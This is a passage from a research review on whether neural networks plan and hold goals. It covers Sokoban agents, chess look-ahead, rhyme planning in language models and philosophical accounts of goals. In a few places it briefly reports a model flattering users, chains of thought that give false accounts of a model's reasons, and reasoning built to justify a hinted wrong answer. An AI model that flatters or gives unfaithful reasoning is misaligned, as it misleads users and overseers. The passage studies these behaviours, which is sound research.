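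The kernels contain part of a transition model, since they encode where a push moves a box and which squares the box cannot enter. The agent was never trained to predict these things separately. Because the same kernels apply everywhere on the board, the procedure can also work on boards larger than those in training. On a zigzag level, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones because activations faded along the path. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 raised this limit to 25 × 25 and made the level with the two walls solvable at 40 × 40. With a larger multiplier, the plan sometimes got stuck in a loop. For these tests, a small probe replaced the output layers, which accept only the original board size.

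Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. In the main network, the connections behind the competition between paths stayed close to zero for the first 10 million training steps and reached their final pattern by about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers don't know what makes the agent sometimes push one box part of the way, move another and then return to the first. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

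In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used the Sokoban research to test AI agents as researchers. Du and Chung gave teams of agents the trained Sokoban player and asked them whether and how such players plan. The teams combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and over three runs the teams recovered 8.33 of them on average, or about 76%. Other systems for automated research recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings. The teams did well at finding representations of future moves but less well at using them to change the player's behaviour, and they did not discover that the player searches from both boxes and targets.

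GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and a blinded expert assessment largely matched its grades. Chung also co-wrote the original Sokoban paper. The models could have encountered that paper during training, though if memory alone were enough, the other systems should have done better with the same models. The test somewhat supports the original findings, because the teams chose their own probes and still found similar representations, but the question they received already suggested looking for plans.

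### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, researchers have found representations of future moves in a much larger network, but they know less about how it produces them. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that takes in a position and assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass. Its developers had trained it to imitate the results of searches that used an earlier network, so unlike the Sokoban agents, it learned from examples produced by an explicit planner. This makes it close to the case that Guez and colleagues imagined.

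Jenner and colleagues tested the network on 22,500 puzzles with one winning first move. They chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should represent that move before it chooses the first.

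The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They took the replacement activations from a slightly altered position, chosen so that the change affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Patching the square where the third move ends, at layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

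The network passes this information from the third move's square to the first move's square partly through one attention head, a component that moves information between squares. Setting a single number in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles where the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. They did the same for knights and bishops. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't yet reached, which is close to predicting the consequences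 of a move.

A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. All these results come from difficult puzzles that the network solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle and did not examine whether the network compares alternatives.

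Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far ahead a chess network looks and whether it compares alternatives. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, though the strength of the effect depended on which moves ended on the same square. Cruz also found signs of the seventh move, which probes decoded with low accuracy, and considers it close to the network's limit. In a separate set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, altering the squares relevant to one line often made the network switch to the other, which is some evidence that it considers more than one continuation.

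The evidence is less clear for the opponent's moves. Probes could find information about the second and fourth moves, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. A search normally depends on the opponent's best reply, but Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply may leave the first move looking just as good.

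### Could heuristics be enough?

A network might also choose good moves with a large collection of heuristics, which are rules that use the current position without calculating later moves. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could recognise this from where the pieces are. Jenner and colleagues point out that transformers tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which would suit combining many heuristics.

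A large enough collection of learned patterns could explain some of the chess results. If the network had learned the pattern of a knight sacrifice followed by a rook checkmate, the rook's future square would be part of that pattern. Patching that square would then affect the first move, and a probe could predict the third, even if the network never worked through the sequence. The results for the piece heads are harder to explain this way, because they depend on what a particular piece could do after moving. But researchers have traced less of the computation in chess than in Sokoban, so learned patterns are harder to rule out in chess.

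The Sokoban network stores a route, revises it and fails on many levels when it loses the stored route, which is evidence against the idea that it goes straight from the current position to a move. Memorised layouts would also not explain why the same kernels can solve a 40 × 40 level after a small change to their strength. Each kernel is a simple rule, such as "continue in the same direction", and the network plans by applying such rules repeatedly. Cruder tendencies, such as its preference for straight paths, affect which plan it settles on.

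Heuristics can also override a plan after the network has found it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the chess network would choose if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. In one puzzle that the network eventually solved, it first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks and then a quiet rook move, before choosing the correct knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, the network favoured the correct move at an intermediate layer but finally chose a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, in all of which the network found the rest of the solution once the first move had been played for it.

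Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since the third move's square had an unusually large effect and probes could decode the move. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions over aggressive ones. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the network learned to imitate search results, which would put almost all their weight on the correct move.

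The network also has a value output, which was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the policy's chosen move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

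## Plans inside language models

A Sokoban agent gets most of its reward for finishing a level, so training favours networks that work out a route in advance. Pretraining scores a language model on one token at a time, so it is less obvious why it would favour models that prepare for later tokens. Even so, the model's activations often contain information about words several tokens ahead. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to planning.

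### Preparing for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why what a model computes at one token helps it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help it predict the next token but will help further on. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, when a model reads "The keys", registering the plural already helps because the next word might be "are". If the text continues with "to the old cabinet", the same information helps the model predict "are" after "cabinet".

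A probe can't tell these explanations apart, because either could produce the same activations. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training. Let *L_j* be the model's error at position *j*, and let *θ_i* be its weights as used at position *i*. (The weights are the same everywhere, but the calculation treats each use separately.) Ordinary training follows the sum of

∂*L_j*/∂*θ_i*

over all positions *i* and all *j* from *i* onwards. The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* adjust the computation at position *i* because of its effect on a later prediction, and only these terms encourage pre-caching. Myopic training leaves them out, as in the Othello comparison. The difference in error between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

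The researchers first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch. The correct output is *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the current output never depends on that sine. The table gives the error divided by the probability that the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

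| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

In the first row, the chance that the switch stays off for the next ten positions is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the model never needs about 90% of the sines. Ordinary training still produced a network that pre-cached. A linear probe could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, and it couldn't have calculated the sine from the number because the two have almost no linear relationship.

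On ordinary text, GPT-2 performed almost as well with myopic training as with ordinary training, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap in performance was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, a larger open model, so pre-caching seems to increase with scale. But the gap is an average over a body of text, so it can't be used to identify any particular internal state. Pre-caching is also different from planning. A model can store a sine for use in later outputs without representing what any of those outputs will be. And a representation of a planned word might also help with the next word, in which case it would count as a breadcrumb.

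### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that contains the Dallas experiment. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

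An important part of the circuit was at the newline token, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later raised the probability of that word at the end of the line. These features represent the words in general, not only as plans. For example, a feature for "green" from a different poem is active wherever the word "green" appears.

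When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. When they added "green" instead, it could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This edit worked only at the newline token. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison with a starving animal.

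Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their examples, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their transcoder may have missed the features. The experiment shows that the model can choose a line's last word in advance, but not how often it does.

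### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyming experiment into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to produce preceding words that make the planned word fit.

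In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin may meet the forward condition but probably not the backward one, because the model doesn't need that representation to write "is". In the carrot couplet, the representation of "rabbit" meets both, because suppressing it changed the last word and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on simpler text, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the right article depends on a word the model has not yet written. They collected 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, 105 of which required "an", and tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

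| Model size (billions of weights) | How often it wrote "an" when required | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model was wrong |
| 14 | More than 80% of the time | Many active whether it was right or wrong |

In a similar test with numbers, the smaller models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb. They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb before it, so their failures weren't simply due to not knowing the answer.

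In the model with 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". In cases where a model had succeeded, setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs the planned word only to choose "an" instead.

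The "accountant" features might also have promoted "an" directly, without any features for choosing an article, if their direction in activation space resembled the direction that increases the output for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features.

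The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that choosing "an" is just the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears before "is 1 dog left", which is hardly a fixed phrase. This is a good reason to reject the explanation for the number task, but a weaker one for "an accountant", which is a more natural unit. When the researchers boosted the planning features midway through unrelated stories, the models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is evidence against the single-word explanation, but it also suggests that the features can influence the preceding word only when the context already calls for an article.

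The results varied by language. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features, and editing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", which depends on the noun. In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the most responsive. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan case by case, where planning reduces their training error enough, and not through one general mechanism.

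### Rhyming without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the same models on 985 first lines of couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. In most cases, its circuits looked more like improvisation than the circuit in Claude did. The model started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features for an approaching line ending made it attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound. When the researchers activated these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner.

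To test forward planning, researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This meets the condition for forward planning, at least for a sound, if not for a particular word.

An edit can change the words in a line without making them suit the new rhyme, so the test of backward planning needed another step. The researchers removed the last word from the line the model wrote under the edit and from the original line, then had the edited model complete both. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the new line than when completing the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both lines.

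In a few couplets, the models had features closer to Claude's plans, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in simple stories, the models sometimes adapted the words just before the target word, for example by writing "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the largest model's outputs were coherent and contained both the target word and preceding words adapted to it.

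### Evidence from 23 open models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in January 2026. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion weights, and used steering vectors instead of transcoders. They computed each vector from the average activations at the end of first lines with two different rhyme sounds, using 85 lines for each of ten sounds. They then added the vector at a single token.

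When steered towards a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they normally rhymed. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to follow a line ending in "wing". Without steering, it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the words leading up to a rhyme prepared for it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models restored the right rhyme sound more often than chance, even though they no longer had the first line to rhyme with. The rates were similar for lines written under steering, where the right answer was the sound the model had been steered toward. This rules out the explanation that the subject of the first line alone made certain rhyming words more likely.

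Maar and colleagues also asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and, in all 23 models, how often "a" or "an" came before it. They interpret this as backward planning. But the steering vector was built from two averages, one over questions that required "an" and one over questions that required "a", so it may have carried information about the article as well as the noun. In that case, the model could choose the article without using the planned noun. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment is stronger on this point because they edited features that represented the noun and separately tested those features' direct effect on the article.

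Maar and colleagues ran a stricter check on Gemma 3 27B, using questions about how many objects remained. When the question was how many of 7 keys remain after 4 are lost, the correct answer began "are 3". Steering the model towards answers of one made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers supplied "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have changed the number other than through the verb, which is evidence that the steering vector represented the number. Prompts of this kind responded most to steering, which often failed to change the number in other prompts.

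### Where a rhyme can be read and where it is used

A model may represent a future word in one place but generate it using information from another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. They call activations planning-compatible if a probe can decode the future rhyme from them much better than from activations at other tokens. They call the location of activations a causally active planning site only if replacing the activations there changes the rhyme.

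Probes could detect the future rhyme at the newline token, and in the largest model of each family they worked clearly better there than at the first token of the second line. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a first line with a different ending. For example, a model might continue a line ending in "fright" with a rhyme on "night". With activations from a line ending in "fear", it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations of every layer at one token.

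| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, that effect dropped sharply, and patching the newline began to change the rhyme instead. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. When they passed the new rhyme to the newline only through these heads, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, close to the 63% they got by replacing the whole state at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 outputs for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the contrast with the other models is large, and it also appeared when the researchers used steering vectors on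 a larger set of prompts.

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the rhyme could therefore be decoded at the newline but had almost no effect there. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may collect information from the word before it that no later computation uses. Hanna and Ameisen also found information that could be decoded but had little effect. Their test was based on work by Dong and colleagues, who had treated successful decoding as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at that token with those from another story, the model wrote the other story's animal less than 10% of the time.

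This result counts against the idea that the state at the end of the prompt determines the animal. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the choice may still depend on several tokens in the prompt, in which case patching one would miss the rest. They also point out that the sentences didn't seem to lead up to any particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

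### How far the studies disagree

The studies agree on much of what happens inside the models. In every model that rhymes well, changing the activations at the end of the first line can change a rhyme several words later. Both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui found that nearly all open models depend on the last word of the line, but that Gemma 3 27B can also use the newline, as Claude Haiku 3.5 does. Maar and colleagues found the same in Gemma 2 9B.

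Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. A representation of the sound of "fright" at the word "fright" describes text that is already there. Editing it in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even if the model didn't use that word until it had to produce the last word of the next line. So a successful edit at this token doesn't by itself distinguish planning from improvisation. The "rabbit" features in Claude are better evidence of planning, since "rabbit" appears nowhere in the first line. The open models that Maar and colleagues tested seem to settle on a sound more readily than on a word. Attempts to steer them towards a particular word had limited success. Steering between "light" and "night" changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

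The studies disagree about backward planning in couplets. Maar and colleagues report it in all 23 models, including Qwen models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in Qwen. Their different measures could explain much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the second still made its own rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed each version. The steering was already pushing the model towards that sound, so any help from the words in between would have been harder to detect.

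When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off, the model completed its original lines with the original rhyme almost every time, but completed the lines written under steering with that rhyme only about 60% of the time. This suggests that the wording somewhat favours one rhyme over another. They treat the difference cautiously because they had selected couplets in which the model originally rhymed, which inflates the rate for the original lines. Together, the results support a modest amount of backward planning, perhaps only in the last few words of a line, but neither measure shows that a model arranged the whole line around its ending.

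The two studies also report that planning starts at different model sizes, largely because they use different criteria. Maar and colleagues count any reliable shift in the right direction, which they see in models with 1 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen look for consistent success, which in the article task begins at 14 billion, though they also describe early forms of the mechanism at 4 and 8 billion. Conclusions about scale from one model family may also not carry over to another, since in Maar and colleagues' tests the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B.

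### How far ahead the plans reach

Language models plan a short distance ahead. In "an accountant", the model prepares for the word after the next one, and in phrases such as "in the night" it prepares a word or so further ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict future tokens in ordinary text, but at a distance of eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing common words. The long-term channels of the Sokoban network, by comparison, represent moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead.

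A planned rhyme also contains less detail than a Sokoban route. It specifies only the ending, and the model fills in the rest of the line, whereas the Sokoban network represents the route square by square. The evidence from couplets doesn't fully meet the three requirements that Bush and colleagues set for planning. Claude forms candidate endings in advance, and they influence what it writes, but the experiments don't show that it compares "rabbit" and "habit" by predicting the lines they would lead to.

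Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining might produce so little planning. If a model does not plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" for the model to continue from, so the mistake affects only one token. A model trained by reward on its own text has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. Consistent with this explanation, Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on their planning measures. But instruction-tuned models also rhyme better, and base models did slightly better in Hanna and Ameisen's article task, so the effect of later training is unclear.

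Tasks such as writing code or working through a long argument could require plans that extend much further ahead. Ma and Rui name code, prose and multi-step reasoning as the next tests for their method. Researchers have already decoded plans of several actions from a language-model agent in a grid world. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which a prompt hints at a wrong answer and the model writes a chain of thought that justifies it. They regard this as planning, because the answer seems to shape all the reasoning before it. Such a plan would span far more than eight tokens, but the hint remains in the prompt, so the model can use it at every step and need not carry a plan of its own. Hanna and Ameisen could not test such cases, because Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights perform poorly on them.

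## What would make an internal state a goal

The Sokoban network can be described as having the goal of finishing the level, because it extends paths from boxes to targets and withdraws the ones that run into walls. The same kernels start a path at every target on every level, so the network might produce good routes without any state that represents having every box in place. Philosophers disagree about whether a system with a goal must contain a state that specifies an outcome, or need only behave as if it did.

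### Three accounts

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, argued that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. This account requires nothing in particular inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that, on this account, two attributions that predict equally well are both valid, and there is no further fact about which goal the system really has.

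Representational accounts also require an internal state with the right content and the right effects. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes two common ways to decide what a state represents. The first is by the information it carries, so a state that is active whenever a cat appears may represent cats. The second is by its use, so a state may represent cats if strengthening it makes the system look for them. Use matters more for goals, because a goal often concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so no state could have been correlated with it. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. For example, a rat that runs to an empty food bowl can still want food, because running there would get it food if the bowl were full, as it believes.

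A system's internal state may not be enough to determine its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Chalmers discusses how what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings. He suggests that researchers can usually replace a word such as "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little of the explanation. For the mouse, "something yellow" could replace "cheese" in the same way.

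Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, has argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained on labelled examples are not. Training on labelled examples improves each output separately, whereas training by reward also takes into account how an output changes what the system encounters next. A system trained by reward therefore uses the effects of its actions to do well over a whole episode. This could explain how a goal comes to belong to the system as well as to its designers. But reward can also produce a fixed response that no longer depends on its outcome, so having been trained by reward doesn't show that a system has a goal now.

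### Four test cases

Four simple cases show where the accounts differ. A thermostat set to 70 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that. A lookup table lists a perfect move for every possible chess position. A rat with a habit turns left at a junction because turning left has often led to food. Another rat changes its route when an experimenter moves the food or makes it worthless.

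| Case | Does attributing a goal predict behaviour? | Does a state specify the outcome and direct behaviour? | Did reward produce the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but so does a simple description of the device | Yes, in a minimal way | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | No | Only if reward training filled in the table |
| Habit | Until circumstances change | No | Yes |
| Rat that adapts | Yes | Probably | Yes |

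Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Its setting specifies an outcome, its sensor supplies information, and together they control the heating. Changing the setting changes what the thermostat does at many temperatures. By this standard, goals are common, and systems differ mainly in how many outcomes they can aim for and how flexibly they use information.

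The lookup table is the hardest case for Dennett's account, because no observer could tell its moves from those of a player that searches for checkmate. Yet none of the table's entries specifies checkmate. Making the table play to lose would mean rewriting its entries one by one, whereas changing a single goal state in the searching player would redirect its moves in every position. A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build so large a table, and that any buildable system that played perfectly would have to calculate its moves. This is a fair reply about chess, but small environments do allow complete tables, and a network might memorise much of what it needs for a narrow task.

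### The devaluation test

Psychologists use devaluation to distinguish goals from habits. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. The experimenter then returns the lever but withholds the food, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less from the start, it has combined two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now worth avoiding. A rat with a habit keeps pressing, because nothing has yet happened at the lever to weaken the response.

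*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a related test in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old location, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. Moving the water changes what the rat needs to know, while making food worthless changes what it should want. A system can respond to one kind of change and not the other. For example, a thermostat responds when an open window cools the room, but it can't detect that nobody needs the room to be warm.

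To run the test on a network, researchers would freeze its weights so that no further training could change its responses. They would then signal, through an input the network can use, that an outcome has moved or lost its value. They would measure the network's first choice, before it had received the result of any action under the new conditions. The slot-machine network that learned with frozen weights wouldn't pass just by abandoning a machine that stopped paying, because it would have learned of the change by pulling the lever.

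An agent can also fail this test despite having a goal. The Sokoban agent has no input that could indicate that a target has become worthless. If it kept pushing boxes there, it might be acting from habit or pursuing a goal that the researchers had failed to change. They could avoid this problem by editing the internal state that they think specifies the outcome. If they are right, the edit should redirect the agent from many starting points, by a route that suits each one, without changing its representation of its surroundings.

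Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to a behavioural devaluation test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through text-based grids. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key it needed and reached the goal every time. In others, the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

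In most runs without a door, the model ignored the key, as an agent would if it wanted the key only as a means to the goal. In the remaining runs, its attraction to the key looks more like a habit. But the researchers hadn't trained the model to fetch keys in these grids, so the attraction may come from its earlier training, where keys in games and stories are usually worth having.

### How goals combine

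A rat can pass the devaluation test only if it can combine what it wants with something it has just learned. Abel and Ho suggest that combining the two is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In their example, a runner who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching helps and starts doing it, though nobody has rewarded her for it. Goals also combine with each other. If she wants both to run a marathon and to avoid injury, she will still train, but will increase the distance gradually.

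Combining goals is different from blending the behaviours that serve them. Suppose a rat knows the best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and the best route for the same large cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, whereas if it combines the goals, it works out a new route that collects all three. Researchers could test a network for this ability by training it on separate goals and then giving it a new combination. A network that had only learned a response for each goal would probably fail.

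Abel and Ho also distinguish a goal's form from its meaning, which they take to be the preferences it expresses among ways of behaving. Wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more have much the same meaning, but the second is more useful for planning, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of every restaurant to avoid. Two networks could therefore have the same goal, judged by what they do, but represent it differently. The form one network uses might also help it learn faster or cope better with new situations.

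### A log of beliefs and goals

The same goal leads to different actions when a system has different beliefs, so researchers need to identify both. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it is raining". Chalmers argues that finding concepts in a network is not enough to identify these attitudes. If features for "earthquake" and "city" are active, the network may represent that an earthquake has hit the city or that none has. It may also treat the earthquake as a fact, a possibility or something to bring about.

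Chalmers proposes a thought log, a program that would list a system's important attitudes as the system runs. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log could instead cover only active attitudes, which in a neural network would be in the activations. Inactive attitudes, such as a belief about the capital of France when the text is about cooking, would be in the weights.

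Current methods find beliefs more easily than goals. To train a probe for the state of an Othello board, researchers label each example by looking at the board. They can't label goals this way unless they already know what the network's goals are. Sparse dictionaries don't need labels, but they mostly reveal concepts. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered its users. As Chalmers notes, a model can flatter users without having the goal of flattering anyone, or even the concept of flattery. A chain of thought can state a goal, but it often gives a false account of why the model did something. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers wrote, produce something closer to the log of a system's beliefs and goals that he proposed, though many of the claims in their descriptions are wrong.

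Some philosophers think that belief and desire are too crude for a science of the mind, and AI systems may differ so much from people that the terms mislead. Chalmers expects researchers to refine these concepts, and he accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better. He defends propositional attitudes, such as belief and desire, because they capture patterns that a low-level description misses and give reasons that people can understand. These attitudes are most useful for describing a network if the same attributed goal keeps predicting its behaviour as its beliefs change, which the devaluation test also examines.

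### What a reward function can't express

Reinforcement learning researchers usually write a goal as a reward function and assume that the agent should maximise its total reward. The simplest kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the agent's current situation and not on how it got there. Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 theorem showing that Markov rewards can't express some ways of dividing all possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses such a division if every acceptable policy earns more total reward than every unacceptable one.

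For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Either turn in the first room leads to the second, and either turn in the second leads to the exit. The agent behaves acceptably if it turns the same way twice. The reward may depend on the room and the agent's turn there, with *a* for left and *b* for right in the first room, and *c* for left and *d* for right in the second.

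| Turns | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | *a* + *c* |
| Right, right | Yes | *b* + *d* |
| Left, right | No | *a* + *d* |
| Right, left | No | *b* + *c* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable totals would add up to more, so no choice of numbers can work. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor.

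The designers can solve the problem by including the agent's first turn in the description of the second room and rewarding the second turn if it matches the first. So the theorem shows only that rewards can't express such aims when the description of the situation leaves out the relevant history. But a researcher who tried to explain this agent by a reward for each room would find that none fitted, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal.

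### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. The formula measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a particular utility function *U* than by guessing at random. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better outcomes.

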